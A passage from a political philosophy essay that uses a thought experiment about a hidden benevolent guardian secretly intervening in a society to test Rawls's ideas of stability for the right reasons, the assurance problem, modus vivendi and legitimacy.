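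How often the guardian acts also matters. A society that needs rescuing once a century handles nearly all of its disturbances itself. If it needed rescuing every month, the disasters would be normal disturbances for it, and it would not even be practically stable.

The guardian must also judge which shocks are too great for citizens to correct on their own. Suppose some generals plan a coup, and the guardian arranges for their messages to reach the police the night before. Without the leak, the coup might have succeeded, or half a million people might have filled the streets, the soldiers might have refused to shoot, and the country might have become more attached to its constitution. A guardian that can predict the outcome perfectly will know when to hold back, but one that is only cautious will often act early because some disasters can't be undone. It will therefore sometimes stop citizens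 from making a correction they could have made themselves.

The exception does not justify a steering guardian. A party that wants to take away a minority's vote and leads by two points is a serious danger, but it is the kind of danger that citizens' sense of justice is meant to counter.

### Why a good record proves little

A guardian hides the difference between a stable society and an unstable one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a corrupt government leaves a country 10 points away from full justice. With the guardian's help, the gap shrinks by a fifth each year in either kind of society. Without that help, courts and voters in a self-correcting society reduce the gap by a tenth each year, but in a self-undermining society it grows by a tenth each year because those who gain from injustice use their gains to get more.

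| Year | Either society with the guardian | Self-correcting society alone | Self-undermining society alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 8.1 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 5.12 | 7.29 | 13.31 |

By Rawls's definition, only the self-correcting society is stable, but under the guardian both societies have the same history. Without the guardian, the self-correcting society would have reached 9 points in the first year and the self-undermining society 11. The guardian brings both down to 8. The record doesn't show whether it removed 1 point or 3, and even the guardian may not know, because it never sees how the country would have fared alone. A historian in either country would see a quick recovery and probably credit the voters.

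The guardian could settle the question by doing nothing for a year and seeing whether the departure fell to 9 or rose to 11. But if it rose, people would suffer the extra injustice, and a benevolent guardian might not think the knowledge worth that risk.

Observers of ordinary democracies also have little evidence. Joshua Cohen, in *Reflections on Democracy’s Fragility*, points out that even the oldest democracies with universal suffrage have had it for barely a century, and he dates inclusive democracy in the United States only from the Voting Rights Act. Still, people learn more about an ordinary democracy's ability to correct itself with each further decade, while another decade of good results in the guarded society would teach them almost nothing about its ability to do so.

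The hidden rates could also change. If citizens get used to seeing injustices disappear, they might stop watching for them, and the society could slowly undermine its own ability to correct injustice. The guardian would then be responsible for more of each recovery, but the record would stay the same. The guardian's help could instead make citizens better at correcting injustice. Which is more likely depends on how people acquire a sense of justice.

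### The three psychological laws

Rawls thinks inherent stability normally grows with time, up to some limit, because three psychological laws strengthen one another. The laws are based on reciprocity, "a tendency to answer in kind". We come to care about people and institutions because we see that they act for our good. He takes the first law from Rousseau's *Emile*, where a child's instinctive liking turns into love when the child sees that someone means to help.

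According to the first law, if family institutions are just, and parents love their child and show it by caring for the child's good, the child recognizes their love and comes to love them in return. Suppose a father works nights and hardly sees his daughter. The guardian arranges for him to move to the day shift, and he spends his evenings teaching her to read. She correctly recognizes that he loves her. The law works as usual because the guardian only gave him time to show his love.

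Now suppose the father is indifferent, and the guardian sends the girl birthday presents in his name. She may come to love him, but she is responding to love that doesn't exist. A shaping guardian could fix this by making him love her. Her belief that he loves her would then be true, though she would be badly mistaken about where his love came from.

The second law concerns associations, from a sports team to a whole country, and applies to people who have already formed attachments in their families. If an arrangement is just and everyone knows it is, these people develop friendly feelings and trust toward the other members as those members "with evident intention" do their part. In a village below sea level, for example, each household might owe a day's work on the dike every month. When Ruth, a villager, sees her neighbors digging in the rain, she takes it as a sign of goodwill, because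 the dike protects her too.

Then a third of the households stop coming, and the guardian repairs their stretches at night. Ruth walks along the dike, finds all of it sound, and trusts everyone. Her trust is mistaken only toward the households that stopped. The appearance of good intentions may affect her as much as real good intentions would. The guardian can hide these households' failure from Ruth, but they know they stayed home and have noticed that the dike held, so they learn that their work makes no difference.

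The third law explains how people become attached to justice itself. People who have formed the earlier attachments acquire a sense of justice as they recognize that they and those they care about benefit from their society's institutions, provided these institutions are just and publicly known to be just. This attachment can unite a large society, where, as Rawls puts it, "no citizen is a friend to all".

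A woman from the minority that nearly lost the vote believes that the constitution and her fellow citizens protected her, and her loyalty to both grows. The benefit is real, but part of it came from the guardian. If she knew this, she would presumably feel that she owed the guardian something. Because she doesn't know, she credits only her country, and may end up with a stronger sense of justice than she would have had in an unguarded society. This gives a defender of steering a good argument. Whatever moral value we place on loyalty with such a history, her sense of justice is now part of the system and could help correct the next injustice without the guardian. The guardian would then be needed only until citizens' sense of justice was strong enough to keep the society stable.

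A backstop guardian provides less help of this kind, because people can't feel grateful for escaping a virus they never heard about. A hidden rescue also doesn't give them the confidence that comes from knowing others would help them. Rawls considers this confidence the most valuable thing about a duty to help one another, even if we never need the help.

Guiding citizens too closely, however, can keep them from developing their own commitment to justice. Rawls expects citizens who take an interest in politics to learn the principles of justice by constantly applying them, and in doing so to see why the principles are good for everyone. Joshua Cohen describes how Rawls used Germany before Hitler as an example of what happens without this practice. The German parties behaved like pressure groups, each seeking something for its own supporters. They didn't make the broader arguments about justice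 that would have built a stable majority, so the public never developed a broad allegiance to principles of justice.

A steering guardian could have helped Germany's democrats win the elections they lost, but it would not have given voters the education in justice they had missed. Parties that kept winning with its help would have had even less reason to provide that education. Steering strengthens a society only if the loyalty people gain from good results outweighs the practice they lose when someone else produces them, and Rawls's laws don't establish which effect is larger.

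### The assurance problem

Even people who want to be just may not do their part if they think others won't do theirs. Rawls distinguishes this suspicion from the temptation to leave it to others. A taxpayer may cheat because she wants the money for a new kitchen, or because she believes everyone else cheats and doesn't want to be the only one who pays. Mutual fear also makes disarmament agreements difficult, and Rawls notes that it can keep even people who are just in permanent hostility.

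Another invented example shows the effect of suspicion alone. Suppose that complying with a just rule is worth 3 to a citizen if others comply and 0 if they don't, while refusing is worth 2 either way. She does best when everyone complies, so she isn't tempted to exploit anyone. But if she thinks the chance that others will comply is *p*, complying is worth 3*p* to her on average, which is better than refusing only if *p* is more than two thirds.

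Now let the true chance be 0.5, while the guardian hides enough breaches to keep her estimate at 0.8. She expects 2.4 from complying, so she complies. But on average she gets 1.5, less than the 2 she would get by refusing.

How bad this is depends on why the true chance is so low. Perhaps everyone has the same payoffs as she does, and half of them hold back only out of suspicion. If the guardian raises everyone's estimate to 0.8, they will all comply, and their trust will prove justified. After this one deception, the guardian can leave, and people can keep the arrangement going themselves. This is probably the most attractive case for a steering guardian.

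But perhaps half the population would refuse to comply no matter what they believed. The estimate of 0.8 would then stay false, and honest citizens would lose out by being honest for as long as the deception lasted. The guardian could make up for what the others fail to contribute, as it did at the dike, so that complying really is worth 3, but it would have to keep doing so indefinitely.

A public enforcer can secure compliance without deceiving anyone. Suppose the state fines people who refuse, and the fine lowers the value of refusing from 2 to 1. Our citizen now complies if the chance that others will comply is more than one third. She can know that the true chance is 0.5 and still comply, because complying is then worth 1.5 to her and refusing is worth 1. Everyone else knows about the fine too, so she has good reason to expect more of them to comply than before.

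Rawls thinks that even a well-ordered society needs penalties of this kind, because it is hard to imagine a successful voluntary income tax. The penalties can be mild, and the state may never have to use them. They serve mainly as people's "security to one another".

A society can have police and still be inherently stable, because the police in Rawls's society reassure people who already want to do their part, giving them a true reason to trust one another. A guardian that hides breaches gives them a false reason, so its defenders can't justify it by comparing it to the police. If the police were there mainly to frighten people who had no wish to be just, Weithman would count that stability as imposed too.

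Weithman argues that Rawls's main answer to the assurance problem lies in citizens' characters. He illustrates it with two machine gunners who hold an advance post in front of their city. If both stay, they have an even chance of capture. If one deserts, he gets home safely, and the other has a 90 percent chance of being killed. If both desert, they have a 70 percent chance of capture. The pair does best if both stay, but each gunner does better by deserting, whatever the other does. Their commander could threaten to punish deserters. But if each gunner sees a life of honor as good for him when others live that way too, and each knows this about the other, both will stay without a threat.

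In a well-ordered society, on this account, citizens give their sense of justice a governing place in their whole plan of life, rather than calculating whether to be just each time they pay a tax or keep a promise. They also know that others have done the same. Rawls can then explain stability without a Hobbesian sovereign or what Weithman calls a dominant ideology. Suppose two gunners are defending a city and one runs away. A steering guardian would be like someone who secretly takes his place and fires his gun. The other gunner hears the firing and stays, which keeps the city safe, but he stays because he wrongly thinks his comrade is still there.

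### Can public argument provide assurance?

By the time he wrote *Political Liberalism*, Rawls no longer thought citizens would share all the ideals that had supported this mutual trust. *The Fragility of Consensus* (Thrasher and Vallier 2013) argues that public reason then became his main way of providing assurance. When citizens defend their positions on basic political questions in terms that others can accept, they show they are still committed to the shared conception of justice. Rawls's final view also lets them argue from their religion or philosophy, as long as they offer suitable public reasons in due course.

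Thrasher and Vallier think that assurance of this kind breaks down easily. Suppose a speaker defends a restriction on abortion in religious language. Her listeners can't tell whether she accepts the shared conception and is putting it in her own terms, or has given up on it. Even the right words would be weak evidence, since people can easily say them without meaning them. In a large society, with so many conversations, misunderstandings can multiply. If people comply only when they put the chance of others' compliance above two thirds, and many put it at 0.7, a few misread speeches could lead some to stop complying, and others would notice and stop too.

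Thrasher and Vallier use slightly different payoffs in their own model. Complying is worth 4 if the other side complies and 2 if it doesn't, and refusing is worth 3 either way. This lowers the threshold to one half, but citizens still need assurance.

Thrasher and Vallier support their argument with experiments, though the results are mixed. A review of studies from 1958 to 1992 found that people generally cooperate more if they can talk first, but the effect weakens as the number of interactions grows. In another experiment, cooperation fell when players could talk before every round. In laboratory markets, traders kept buying and selling an asset after its underlying value had fallen to zero, because each was watching what the others did. Thrasher and Vallier concede that the experiments on talk mostly involve small groups with little at stake.

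A Rawlsian can object that, unlike traders in a laboratory, citizens of a well-ordered society want to be just and have observed one another's conduct for years. Thrasher and Vallier answer that the problem can arise without bad motives, because people with a strong sense of justice can still doubt that others will act on what they say. This shows that a breakdown is possible, but we can't infer from the experiments how likely it is in a society like Rawls's.

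Weithman's account, as Thrasher and Vallier report it, makes a breakdown look less likely. On his reading, citizens have to offer public reasons only when their silence would make others doubt them, and trust builds up over many years instead of depending on each debate. Citizens can also watch what others do. Thrasher and Vallier reply that such behavior is hard to interpret, because someone who obeys the law may simply be giving in to social pressure. But a long record of compliance, often when it was costly, is surely better evidence than a speech. A steering guardian falsifies this evidence, which could otherwise make up for the weakness of talk.

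Thrasher and Vallier propose relying less on talk and more on "choreographers," public signals that coordinate people's behavior. Drivers at a busy crossing don't need to study one another's faces if there is a traffic light. Laws and court rulings can work similarly if people recognize them. Citizens would then need to know much less about one another's reasons. Thrasher and Vallier admit that this gives up something Rawls cared about, but they think a more reliable kind of stability is worth the loss.

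A hidden guardian can't be a choreographer, because people can't coordinate by a signal they can't see, just as drivers can't follow an invisible traffic light. But it could secretly keep the public signals working, for instance by making sure that judges who take bribes get caught. Citizens would then follow the courts' rulings and correctly believe that the courts are honest. So the guarded society fares better on Thrasher and Vallier's view than on Rawls's, since citizens can coordinate on public rules without knowing everything that keeps those rules working. But they still need to believe that other drivers will stop at a red light. If the guardian secretly brakes every car that tries to run the light, citizens can't learn how other people drive from years without an accident.

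### If the secret gets out

The thought experiment assumes that nobody ever finds out about the guardian. But whether something is stable depends on how it would respond to disturbances, including ones that never happen, so we can still ask what would happen if a technician accidentally found a complete record of the guardian's work and published it.

If the guardian has been steering, citizens learn that much of their evidence about one another was false. In the example with a threshold of two thirds, they had put the chance of compliance at 0.8. If they discover that it is 0.5, those who complied because they trusted others will stop, but if it is 0.75, they can keep complying.

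In practice, citizens would have trouble finding out how many of them are ready to comply. They may learn from the record which elections the guardian tipped, but not how people would have behaved over the years if they had lived with the real results. Even if nine citizens in ten are ready to comply, a cautious person might now guess that only six in ten are, and stop complying. If enough people reason this way, the guess comes true. A hidden guardian can therefore make a society more fragile than it would have been without one, even if that society was able to correct itself.

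Sincere political argument would suffer too. Joshua Cohen reports that Rawls believed people can generally tell when leaders appeal to justice only to manipulate them, and that such appeals work only because others make them sincerely. After the discovery, citizens would have reason to wonder whether any speech or news story that once moved them had reached them honestly. Cohen worries that deep disagreement about justice can send even reasonable citizens into a spiral of distrust and resentment. The technician's discovery could start a similar spiral among citizens who had agreed about justice until then.

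If people instead discovered a shaping guardian, they would learn that their neighbors really do want to act justly, so the evidence of compliance would be sound. But they might doubt that compliance would last once their neighbors knew where their sense of justice came from.

Disclosing a backstop guardian's record would be much less disruptive. Citizens would have no new reason to distrust one another, because the guardian never interfered with the evidence about who pays taxes or respects other people's rights. The society could still be able to correct injustice after the disclosure, unless people decided to leave that work to the guardian as well.

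The guardian could also prevent a collapse by announcing that it would continue to stop serious injustices. Rawls says that a general belief in the sovereign's effectiveness removes both temptation and suspicion, and belief in the guardian's effectiveness would presumably do the same, since everyone would have just seen its power documented. People would go back to complying, and the institutions might remain as just as before. But citizens would now rely openly on the guardian's power, much as Hobbes's subjects rely on their sovereign.

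## Modus vivendi and whether the label fits

Rawls calls a peace that people keep only while it suits them a modus vivendi. The term fits how some citizens of a steered society deal with one another, but it doesn't describe the relationship between citizens and their guardian, even if citizens rely on the guardian's power as Hobbes's subjects rely on their sovereign.

### Treaties, truces and conditional support

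Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, explains a modus vivendi through a treaty between two states whose aims conflict. Sensible negotiators look for terms that neither state would gain by breaking, and make sure both know this. Each state then keeps the treaty out of national interest, which includes its interest in a reputation for keeping treaties. But each is ready to pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions change. Suppose two countries with equally strong armies agree to share a river evenly. If one of them doubles its army, the agreement is in danger even though neither country has changed its view about the river.

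Rawls also gives the example of religious toleration in the sixteenth century. Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. They might tolerate each other where neither side could win, but either would have stopped once it became dominant. Rawls makes the same contrast in Lecture IV of *Political Liberalism*.

In an overlapping consensus, people share a conception of justice that is itself moral, and they would go on supporting it even if their own view came to dominate the country. Rawls treats this as the test of whether they support it for its own sake. His example of such a consensus includes a religious faith that teaches toleration, the liberal moral philosophy of Kant or Mill, and a group with no complete doctrine who find that political values normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

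Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, adds a case between a truce and a consensus. Some citizens accept constitutional liberties as moral principles, but only as long as their own doctrine doesn't lose ground. If they think a law undermines its position, they are prepared to disobey, even though their liberties are intact and the doctrine is fully secure. For example, 40 percent of a country might belong to one church. Its members sincerely defend religious freedom, but if their share fell to 25 percent, many would defy the law that lets schools teach other faiths on equal terms. Rawls says that such people accept democracy conditionally "and not for the right reasons". He doesn't call this a modus vivendi, and unlike the sixteenth-century churches, these citizens share moral principles with their rivals. But the peace still depends on how strong each group is.

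### Three marks of a modus vivendi

These examples suggest that a modus vivendi has three features: people support it because it serves their interests, they agree on its terms without agreeing on moral principles, and it lasts only as long as the balance of forces does.

| Mark | Backstop guardian | Steering guardian | Shaping guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support from interest | Absent | Absent for most citizens, present for some of the minority's opponents | Absent |
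| Terms without shared moral principles | Absent | Absent for most citizens, present for some of the minority's opponents | Absent |
| Dependence on a lasting balance of forces | Absent, though survival may depend on the guardian | Present in a sense, since justice depends on the guardian's power and goodwill | Partly present, since new prejudices would need new interventions |

Citizens under a backstop guardian support their institutions because they think them just. They would also pass Rawls's test, because if Catholics grew from a third of the population to two thirds, they would still defend the freedom of Protestants and atheists without being forced to. A virus might kill all the citizens without the guardian, but that doesn't make their toleration a modus vivendi.

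Motives in the steered society are more mixed. Some supporters of the party that planned to take away the minority's vote probably just wanted lower taxes. Others wanted the minority to lose its vote, and they tolerate its rights because they cannot yet take them away, much as a sixteenth-century Catholic tolerated Protestants. For them, at least, the constitution is a modus vivendi.

Rawls doesn't think a few such people matter much. As long as they are likely to remain a small minority, other citizens can be confident that power will stay with people who support the principles for their own sake. Other citizens in the steered society have this confidence, but it is misplaced because the minority's opponents and their allies were about to win.

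A steering guardian can also hide conditional support. Suppose it notices that the large church is shrinking and arranges for a few gifted preachers to get better pulpits. Membership stays at 40 percent, so the members never reach the point where they would defy the law. Their neighbors think they are wholehearted democrats, and the members probably think so too, since most people don't know what they would do in circumstances they have never faced.

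Under the shaping guardian, the employers now treat migrants fairly because they think it is right, so neither interest nor a bare agreement on terms explains their conduct. It is less clear how long this would last without the guardian. The employers might keep their new attitude for life, but their children could pick up the old distrust elsewhere.

So an order can depend on a guardian even though nearly everyone in it acts from moral motives. But this is still not quite the dependence Rawls had in mind, because it involves no balance of forces. The river treaty holds because neither country can profitably break it. The guardian, however, could take over the country tomorrow, citizens could do nothing about it, and it holds back only because it is benevolent.

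A defender might correctly add that the guarded society is also free of the bad luck that breaks up treaties, since the thought experiment assumes that the guardian never weakens or changes its mind. The order depends on the guardian but isn't precarious, so Rawls's complaint that a modus vivendi rests on happenstance doesn't apply to it, though a complaint about living at someone else's discretion might.

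### A bargain that one side has never heard of

It is also hard to say who the parties would be. Rossi (2010), in *Modus Vivendi, Consensus, and (Realist) Liberal Legitimacy*, discusses a definition by the philosopher Gerald Gaus that makes this easier to check. According to Gaus, an agreement between A and B is a modus vivendi if it meets four conditions:

1. It promotes the interests, values or goals of both.
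2. It gives neither of them everything they would like.
3. The division of the gains depends crucially on their relative power.
4. Each keeps to it only while judging that it is the best deal available, or that a better one isn't worth the effort.

Let A be the citizens and B the guardian. The citizens get just institutions, and the guardian gets the just society it wants. Neither gets everything, because the citizens go without technology that would reveal the guardian, and the guardian has to let some harm happen to stay hidden. So far the definition fits. But the guardian has nearly all the power and uses it for the citizens' benefit, so the division of the gains doesn't reflect what each side could have extracted from the other. The last condition fails completely, because the citizens don't know they have a deal with the guardian and so can't judge that it's the best they could get.

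Rossi's own definition requires less. Under it, a stable political framework is a modus vivendi if even one party, typically a sizeable group, takes part for prudential reasons or for reasons at odds with a liberal view of citizenship. The minority's opponents in the steered society might be such a group. The steered society would then be a modus vivendi among its citizens, but the guardian still wouldn't be a party to it.

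Schweitzer (2018), in *Motives and Modus Vivendi*, argues that mutuality belongs in any account of how a modus vivendi emerges between people who disagree about how to decide a common matter. The guardian and the citizens decide nothing together. A modus vivendi may not require an agreement, however. Federico Zuolo, writing in Biblioteca della libertà's *Deep Disagreement and Political Legitimacy* (2018), suggests that it may be the unintended result of each side campaigning for something it can't get. His example is the dispute over the treatment of animals, in which both sides go on trying to win. But animal-rights campaigners know that they have opponents, while the citizens can hardly have a modus vivendi with a guardian they have never heard of.

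But a hidden guardian could maintain a modus vivendi between other people. Suppose two religious communities make up 48 and 47 percent of a country, and each would impose its faith on the other if it could. Rawls grants that such a society might have a constitution much like that of the United States, as long as both groups assume that their numbers will stay about equal. They would honor it as a pact for keeping the peace. The guardian could make that assumption true by secretly arranging jobs abroad for some of the younger members of whichever community starts to grow.

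This society has all three marks of a modus vivendi, and its peace might last longer than any real treaty. It differs from the guarded society of the thought experiment, whose citizens are supposed to accept Rawls's two principles. But it helps to separate Rawls's objections, because even with bad luck ruled out, the two communities still see each other as people who would take away their freedom if they could.

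They might not always do so. Rawls describes how a modus vivendi can grow into an overlapping consensus over several generations. At first people accept liberal institutions reluctantly, because the only alternative is endless civil war. Most of them don't hold their religion or philosophy as a complete system, so there is "lots of slippage" between it and their politics. They come to value what the institutions do for them, and if they later notice a conflict with their doctrine, they may well revise the doctrine. Roberta Sala points out in her introduction to the Biblioteca della libertà issue that Rawls admits nothing guarantees this. A guardian that held the balance for a century would at least give the process time, which seems a better use of its power than most. It would then have to stop controlling the numbers to find out whether the communities had changed.

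### Overlapping consensus or benevolent absolutism

If the guarded society is not a modus vivendi, it may be an overlapping consensus among misinformed people. This description is accurate under the backstop guardian. Citizens agree on moral principles, support them on moral grounds, and would keep supporting them if the balance of power among their doctrines shifted. They are wrong about how safe they have been, but none of these features depends on their knowing what has protected them from disaster.

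Under the steering guardian, there is also an overlapping consensus, but it includes fewer people than anyone thinks.

The shaping guardian raises a harder problem, because in Rawls's own account people also change their doctrines without much reflection. He supposes that many citizens come to affirm a political conception without seeing any particular connection to their other views. In a footnote he writes that the political conception slowly "shapes" those views until they cohere with it. If institutions may change people's views this way over a century, it is unclear why a guardian may not do so over a year.

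The important difference is whether people have evidence for their change of mind, not how quickly it happens. Imagine a woman who grew up believing that heretics corrupt a town, but has lived next door to some for forty years, borrowed their tools, and seen the town do fine. If she gives up the belief, she may never have deliberately thought it through, but she has good evidence against it and could cite that evidence if asked why she changed her mind. The employers have no such evidence to cite, because they lost their distrust in their sleep. Rawls wants a free and willing agreement, one that people's considered convictions support on due reflection. The employers might endorse their new attitude if they reflected on it now, and their support would then come closer to what he wanted. But so far they have not had to, so it is safest to say that the shaped society has the form of an overlapping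 consensus, but we don't know whether people's considered convictions support it.

Another candidate is "benevolent absolutism", one of five kinds of society that Rawls describes in his work on international justice, *The Law of Peoples* (1999). Two of the five are well-ordered: liberal peoples, and "decent" peoples, who are not liberal but respect human rights and consult their members. Outlaw states refuse to comply with a reasonable law of peoples, and burdened societies lack the conditions they would need to become well-ordered. Benevolent absolutisms honor human rights but deny their members a meaningful role in political decisions, so they are not well-ordered, although they have a right to defend themselves if attacked.

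Human rights in this sense are a short list, including subsistence, freedom from slavery, some liberty of conscience, personal property and equal treatment of similar cases. Citizens of a steered society have far more. They can also vote and run for office, but that doesn't rule out the label, however absurd it seems, because Rawls asks whether people's role is meaningful. In the steered society, the answer depends on the decision. Voters settle where the railways go, what schools teach and which of several fair tax systems to adopt. If they are about to choose a serious injustice, the guardian settles the matter and lets them think they did. They are like a student driver who does most of the driving but doesn't know that her instructor has a second set of pedals and decides whether the car hits anybody.

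The steering guardian is therefore a benevolent absolute ruler over the most important questions of justice, in a country that otherwise governs itself. Rawls has no category for this mixture. Both a foreign government and the people who live in the country would call it a liberal democracy.

Members of a covertly guided society are in one respect worse off than members of a decent people. Rawls's example of a decent people is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country that doesn't treat its members as free and equal citizens with one vote each. It consults people as members of groups, and they may dissent. Officials must take the dissent seriously and reply conscientiously. Dissenters who are still dissatisfied and explain why are entitled to a fuller reply. If officials refused to listen because they thought the dissenters incompetent, Rawls would call the result a "paternalistic regime".

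Suppose a voter in the steered country complains that the memo spread suspiciously fast. Officials look into it and honestly tell her they found nothing. The guardian knows what happened and will never answer her. In Kazanistan she would have less political power, but those who made the decision would have to defend it to her group.

The label doesn't fit the backstop guardian, which leaves all political decisions to the citizens, though they make some, such as those on laboratory safety, with poor information. It doesn't quite fit the shaping guardian either. If the guardian had removed voters' hostility to the minority a month before the election, it would have controlled the result more thoroughly than by moving a memo. Yet the citizens would have voted as they wished, and the official count would have reflected their votes. We normally picture an absolute ruler as deciding without asking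 what people want, but a shaping guardian could ask them and do as they say, because it has already changed what they want.

### What defenders of modus vivendi would say

Rawls considers a modus vivendi a poor substitute for moral agreement. Several philosophers disagree, and on their view, the guarded society is no better for not being a modus vivendi.

In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), John Gray distinguishes a liberalism that seeks rational agreement on the best way of life from one that seeks terms of peace between different ways of life, and he prefers the second. He judges a regime's legitimacy by its success in mediating conflicts of values, including conflicts between ideals of justice. By that standard, a hidden guardian could do very well. But Gray also says, in a remark Alessandro Ferrara quotes in *Biblioteca della libertà*, that what matters most is how well a regime enables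 people's conflicting values "to be negotiated". A guardian that ends a conflict by moving a memo to the top of a news feed does so without any negotiation.

Ferrara thinks defenders of modus vivendi tend to reintroduce moral values as limits on which kinds of peace are acceptable, without justifying those limits. The steered society is a good test of this objection because it is peaceful. A follower of Gray who dislikes it has to explain why some other value, such as honesty or self-government, should outweigh peace.

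One possible explanation comes from agonistic democracy, the view that politics should give opponents a fair way to fight rather than try to bring them to consensus. Muro Cabral (2023), in *Political realism, modus vivendi and agonistic democracy*, argues that accounts of modus vivendi don't say enough about how to manage conflict and that agonistic democracy can fill the gap. A steering guardian lets opponents fight openly but secretly fixes the result, which defeats the purpose of a fair contest. Vanini (2017), in *Pluralism as It Is, Pluralism as It Should Be*, instead models modus vivendi on compromise. Vanini allows many kinds of reasons for compromising and expects only a "light stability" in return, but does require a willingness to compromise. Citizens of a guarded society can show this willingness toward each other, but the guardian never has to because it never negotiates with anyone.

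Rawls thought that an order based on interests could be stable only by luck, even with skillful constitutional design. Basu (2021) disputes this in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*. Most defenders of modus vivendi add culture, norms and personal values to citizens' motives, but Basu keeps Rawls's definition. Basu uses formal models of democracy to argue that purely self-interested citizens can maintain a modus vivendi through large shifts of power, restrain their own demands, and accept the burdens of cooperating.

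For example, suppose a term in office is worth 10 to a party and a term in opposition is worth 4. If the party rebels after losing an election, it can expect 5 per term, allowing for the damage and the risk that the rebellion fails, or 10 over this term and the next. If it accepts the loss and has a chance *p* of winning next time, it can expect 4 now and 4 + 6*p* next term, or 8 + 6*p* in all. Accepting is better than rebelling if *p* is more than one third. A party with an even chance of winning expects 11, so it accepts the loss even if it has no sense of justice.

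But while the party plans to disenfranchise the minority, a steering guardian will not let it win. The party believes *p* is one half when it is zero, so it expects 11 but will get 8, which is less than it could expect from rebellion. Everyone else is surely better off if the party doesn't rebel, but Basu's argument doesn't cover this case, because the losers in a self-enforcing democracy need a real chance of winning.

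The guardian would also struggle to keep this up. A party with even chances would lose five elections in a row only about 3 percent of the time, so after a few narrow defeats its leaders will look for an explanation. They might suspect fraud, but more likely they will decide that the plan against the minority is losing them votes and drop it. The guardian then has no reason to stop them, and their chance of winning becomes real. This is close to what Basu describes, because the party has moderated its aims out of self-interest, though it acted on a false belief about the voters.

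In *The Moral Standing of Modus Vivendi Arrangements*, Wendt (2016) takes a position between Rawls's dismissal and Gray's praise of such arrangements, arguing that some have better moral standing than others. If so, calling a society a modus vivendi doesn't settle how good it is. An open truce between two churches that have learned to keep their word might deserve more respect than a steered democracy whose citizens are wrong about who decides its elections.

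### Accepting what one doesn't know about

Many of these writers consider it a strength of modus vivendi that real people accept it with the beliefs they already have. David McCabe, for example, looks for liberal terms that actual citizens accept. Gentile explains in *Modus vivendi liberalism, practice-dependence and political legitimacy* that McCabe lets citizens accept these terms for different reasons, whereas Rawls wants reasons that they can share. Gentile objects that McCabe doesn't explain why people with no commitment to liberalism should accept liberal institutions, unless they already believe that everyone's interests matter equally.

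The citizens of the guarded society accept their constitution, but it is doubtful that they accept the guardian. In *Modus vivendi and political legitimacy*, Horton (2019) describes a modus vivendi as a set of arrangements that the parties accept as a basis for conducting their affairs, and traces legitimacy to the judgments of the people subject to it. Horton also thinks that people can show acceptance through their actions, without declaring it. The guarded citizens vote, pay their taxes and obey the courts, so they may seem to have accepted the whole arrangement, including the guardian.

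People's behavior can show that they accept something only if they know about it. A tenant who pays her rent for ten years has accepted the rent and the leaky window. If the landlord has been secretly letting himself in at night to repair the boiler, her payments don't show that she accepts this, even if the boiler works well. Similarly, the citizens have judged their courts and parties but not the guardian.

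Horton excludes acceptance that comes from violence or fear because, according to Sala's summary, these make people dependent and subject them to others. The guarded citizens aren't afraid of anyone, so the exclusion as stated doesn't apply to them. But the reason for it may well apply, at least under the steering guardian, which controls their most important elections without having to frighten them.

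A defender of the guardian can reply that citizens would accept it if they knew. Perhaps they would, especially if it were only a backstop. But this reply gives up the main advantage that modus vivendi has over Rawls's theory. As Rossi explains, critics of Rawls like modus vivendi because it lets people consent on the basis of their actual values, without first idealizing them into reasonable citizens. Appealing to what better-informed citizens would accept idealizes them too. Rossi, who doubts that modus vivendi can support liberal legitimacy, also warns that without a requirement of stability, we could present almost any state of affairs, even anarchy, as the result of an imaginary bargain. The guarded society is perfectly stable, so that requirement doesn't exclude it, and an imaginary bargain with an all-powerful guardian would justify nearly anything the guardian wanted.

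Citizens could actually accept a backstop guardian without discovering it, by passing a law that authorizes secret rescues from extinction. McCabe's standard is much harder for a steering guardian to meet, because the people who have to accept the terms include supporters of the party it defeats. They would have to agree to let someone secretly defeat them whenever they were about to win on that issue.

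## Stability for the right reasons and support that rests on a false belief

Defenders of modus vivendi ask whether people accept their institutions, while Rawls also asks why they accept them and how much they understand. For him, a society is stable for the right reasons when citizens support its just institutions because they think those institutions are just. Their allegiance must also be "reasoned and informed". The guarded citizens correctly believe that their institutions are just but are mistaken about what keeps them just. It isn't obvious whether this mistake makes their allegiance uninformed in Rawls's sense.

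### What makes a reason right

In his 1996 introduction to *Political Liberalism*, Rawls asks how people whose religion rests on the authority of a church or a sacred text can support a liberal democracy wholeheartedly and not merely as a modus vivendi. Young explains in *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation* that such support comes from a desire to act justly.

Rawls thinks that, for a liberal, the explanation of why a conception of justice works in practice "must be of the right kind", which means that the conception wins support by addressing each citizen's reason. A liberal therefore can't treat stability as a purely practical matter, where a philosopher works out principles that seem sound to her and then gets everyone else to go along by any effective method, using persuasion if possible and penalties if not.

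Rawls notes that people normally enter a society by birth and leave it by death, and that its laws can coerce them in between. He argues that in a constitutional democracy this power belongs to all citizens together as equals, so those who use it owe the others reasons they can accept. Without such reasons, he thinks, we could explain how people in power satisfy themselves, by their own convictions, that they are acting properly, but not what makes their power legitimate. The hidden guardian is in this position, since it relies on convictions that are excellent but that no one else has had a chance to examine.

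It counts in the guardian's favor that it enforces only principles the citizens publicly affirm, not a religion or a philosophy. Rawls holds that enforcing a doctrine can be unreasonable even if the doctrine is true. His example is the teaching that there is no salvation outside the church, about which reasonable people will always disagree.

Rawls also defines stability here as a property of a conception of justice, not of a scheme of institutions. The two principles are stable if, once in force, they give people a sense of justice strong enough to keep them in force. They can do this in a society with a backstop guardian, but they had failed to do it in the steered society.

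### Pro tanto, full and public justification

In his "Reply to Habermas" (1995), Rawls describes three steps by which citizens justify a conception of justice. Suppose a city where churches already ring their bells must decide whether a mosque may broadcast its call to prayer.

At the first step, citizens use only political values, such as equal liberty of conscience and everyone's need for sleep. These values suggest the same noise limits for the mosque and the churches. If citizens can use a conception to give reasonable answers of this kind to nearly all fundamental political questions, it is justified *pro tanto*, meaning as far as political values go. In *Patterns of Justification*, Besch interprets this step as showing that citizens can use the conception in public argument.

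Something else a person cares about might still outweigh political values. So at the second step, full justification, each citizen tries to fit the conception into the rest of what she believes. A Muslim may conclude that God doesn't want anyone to be forced to worship, while an atheist may value people's freedom to think for themselves.

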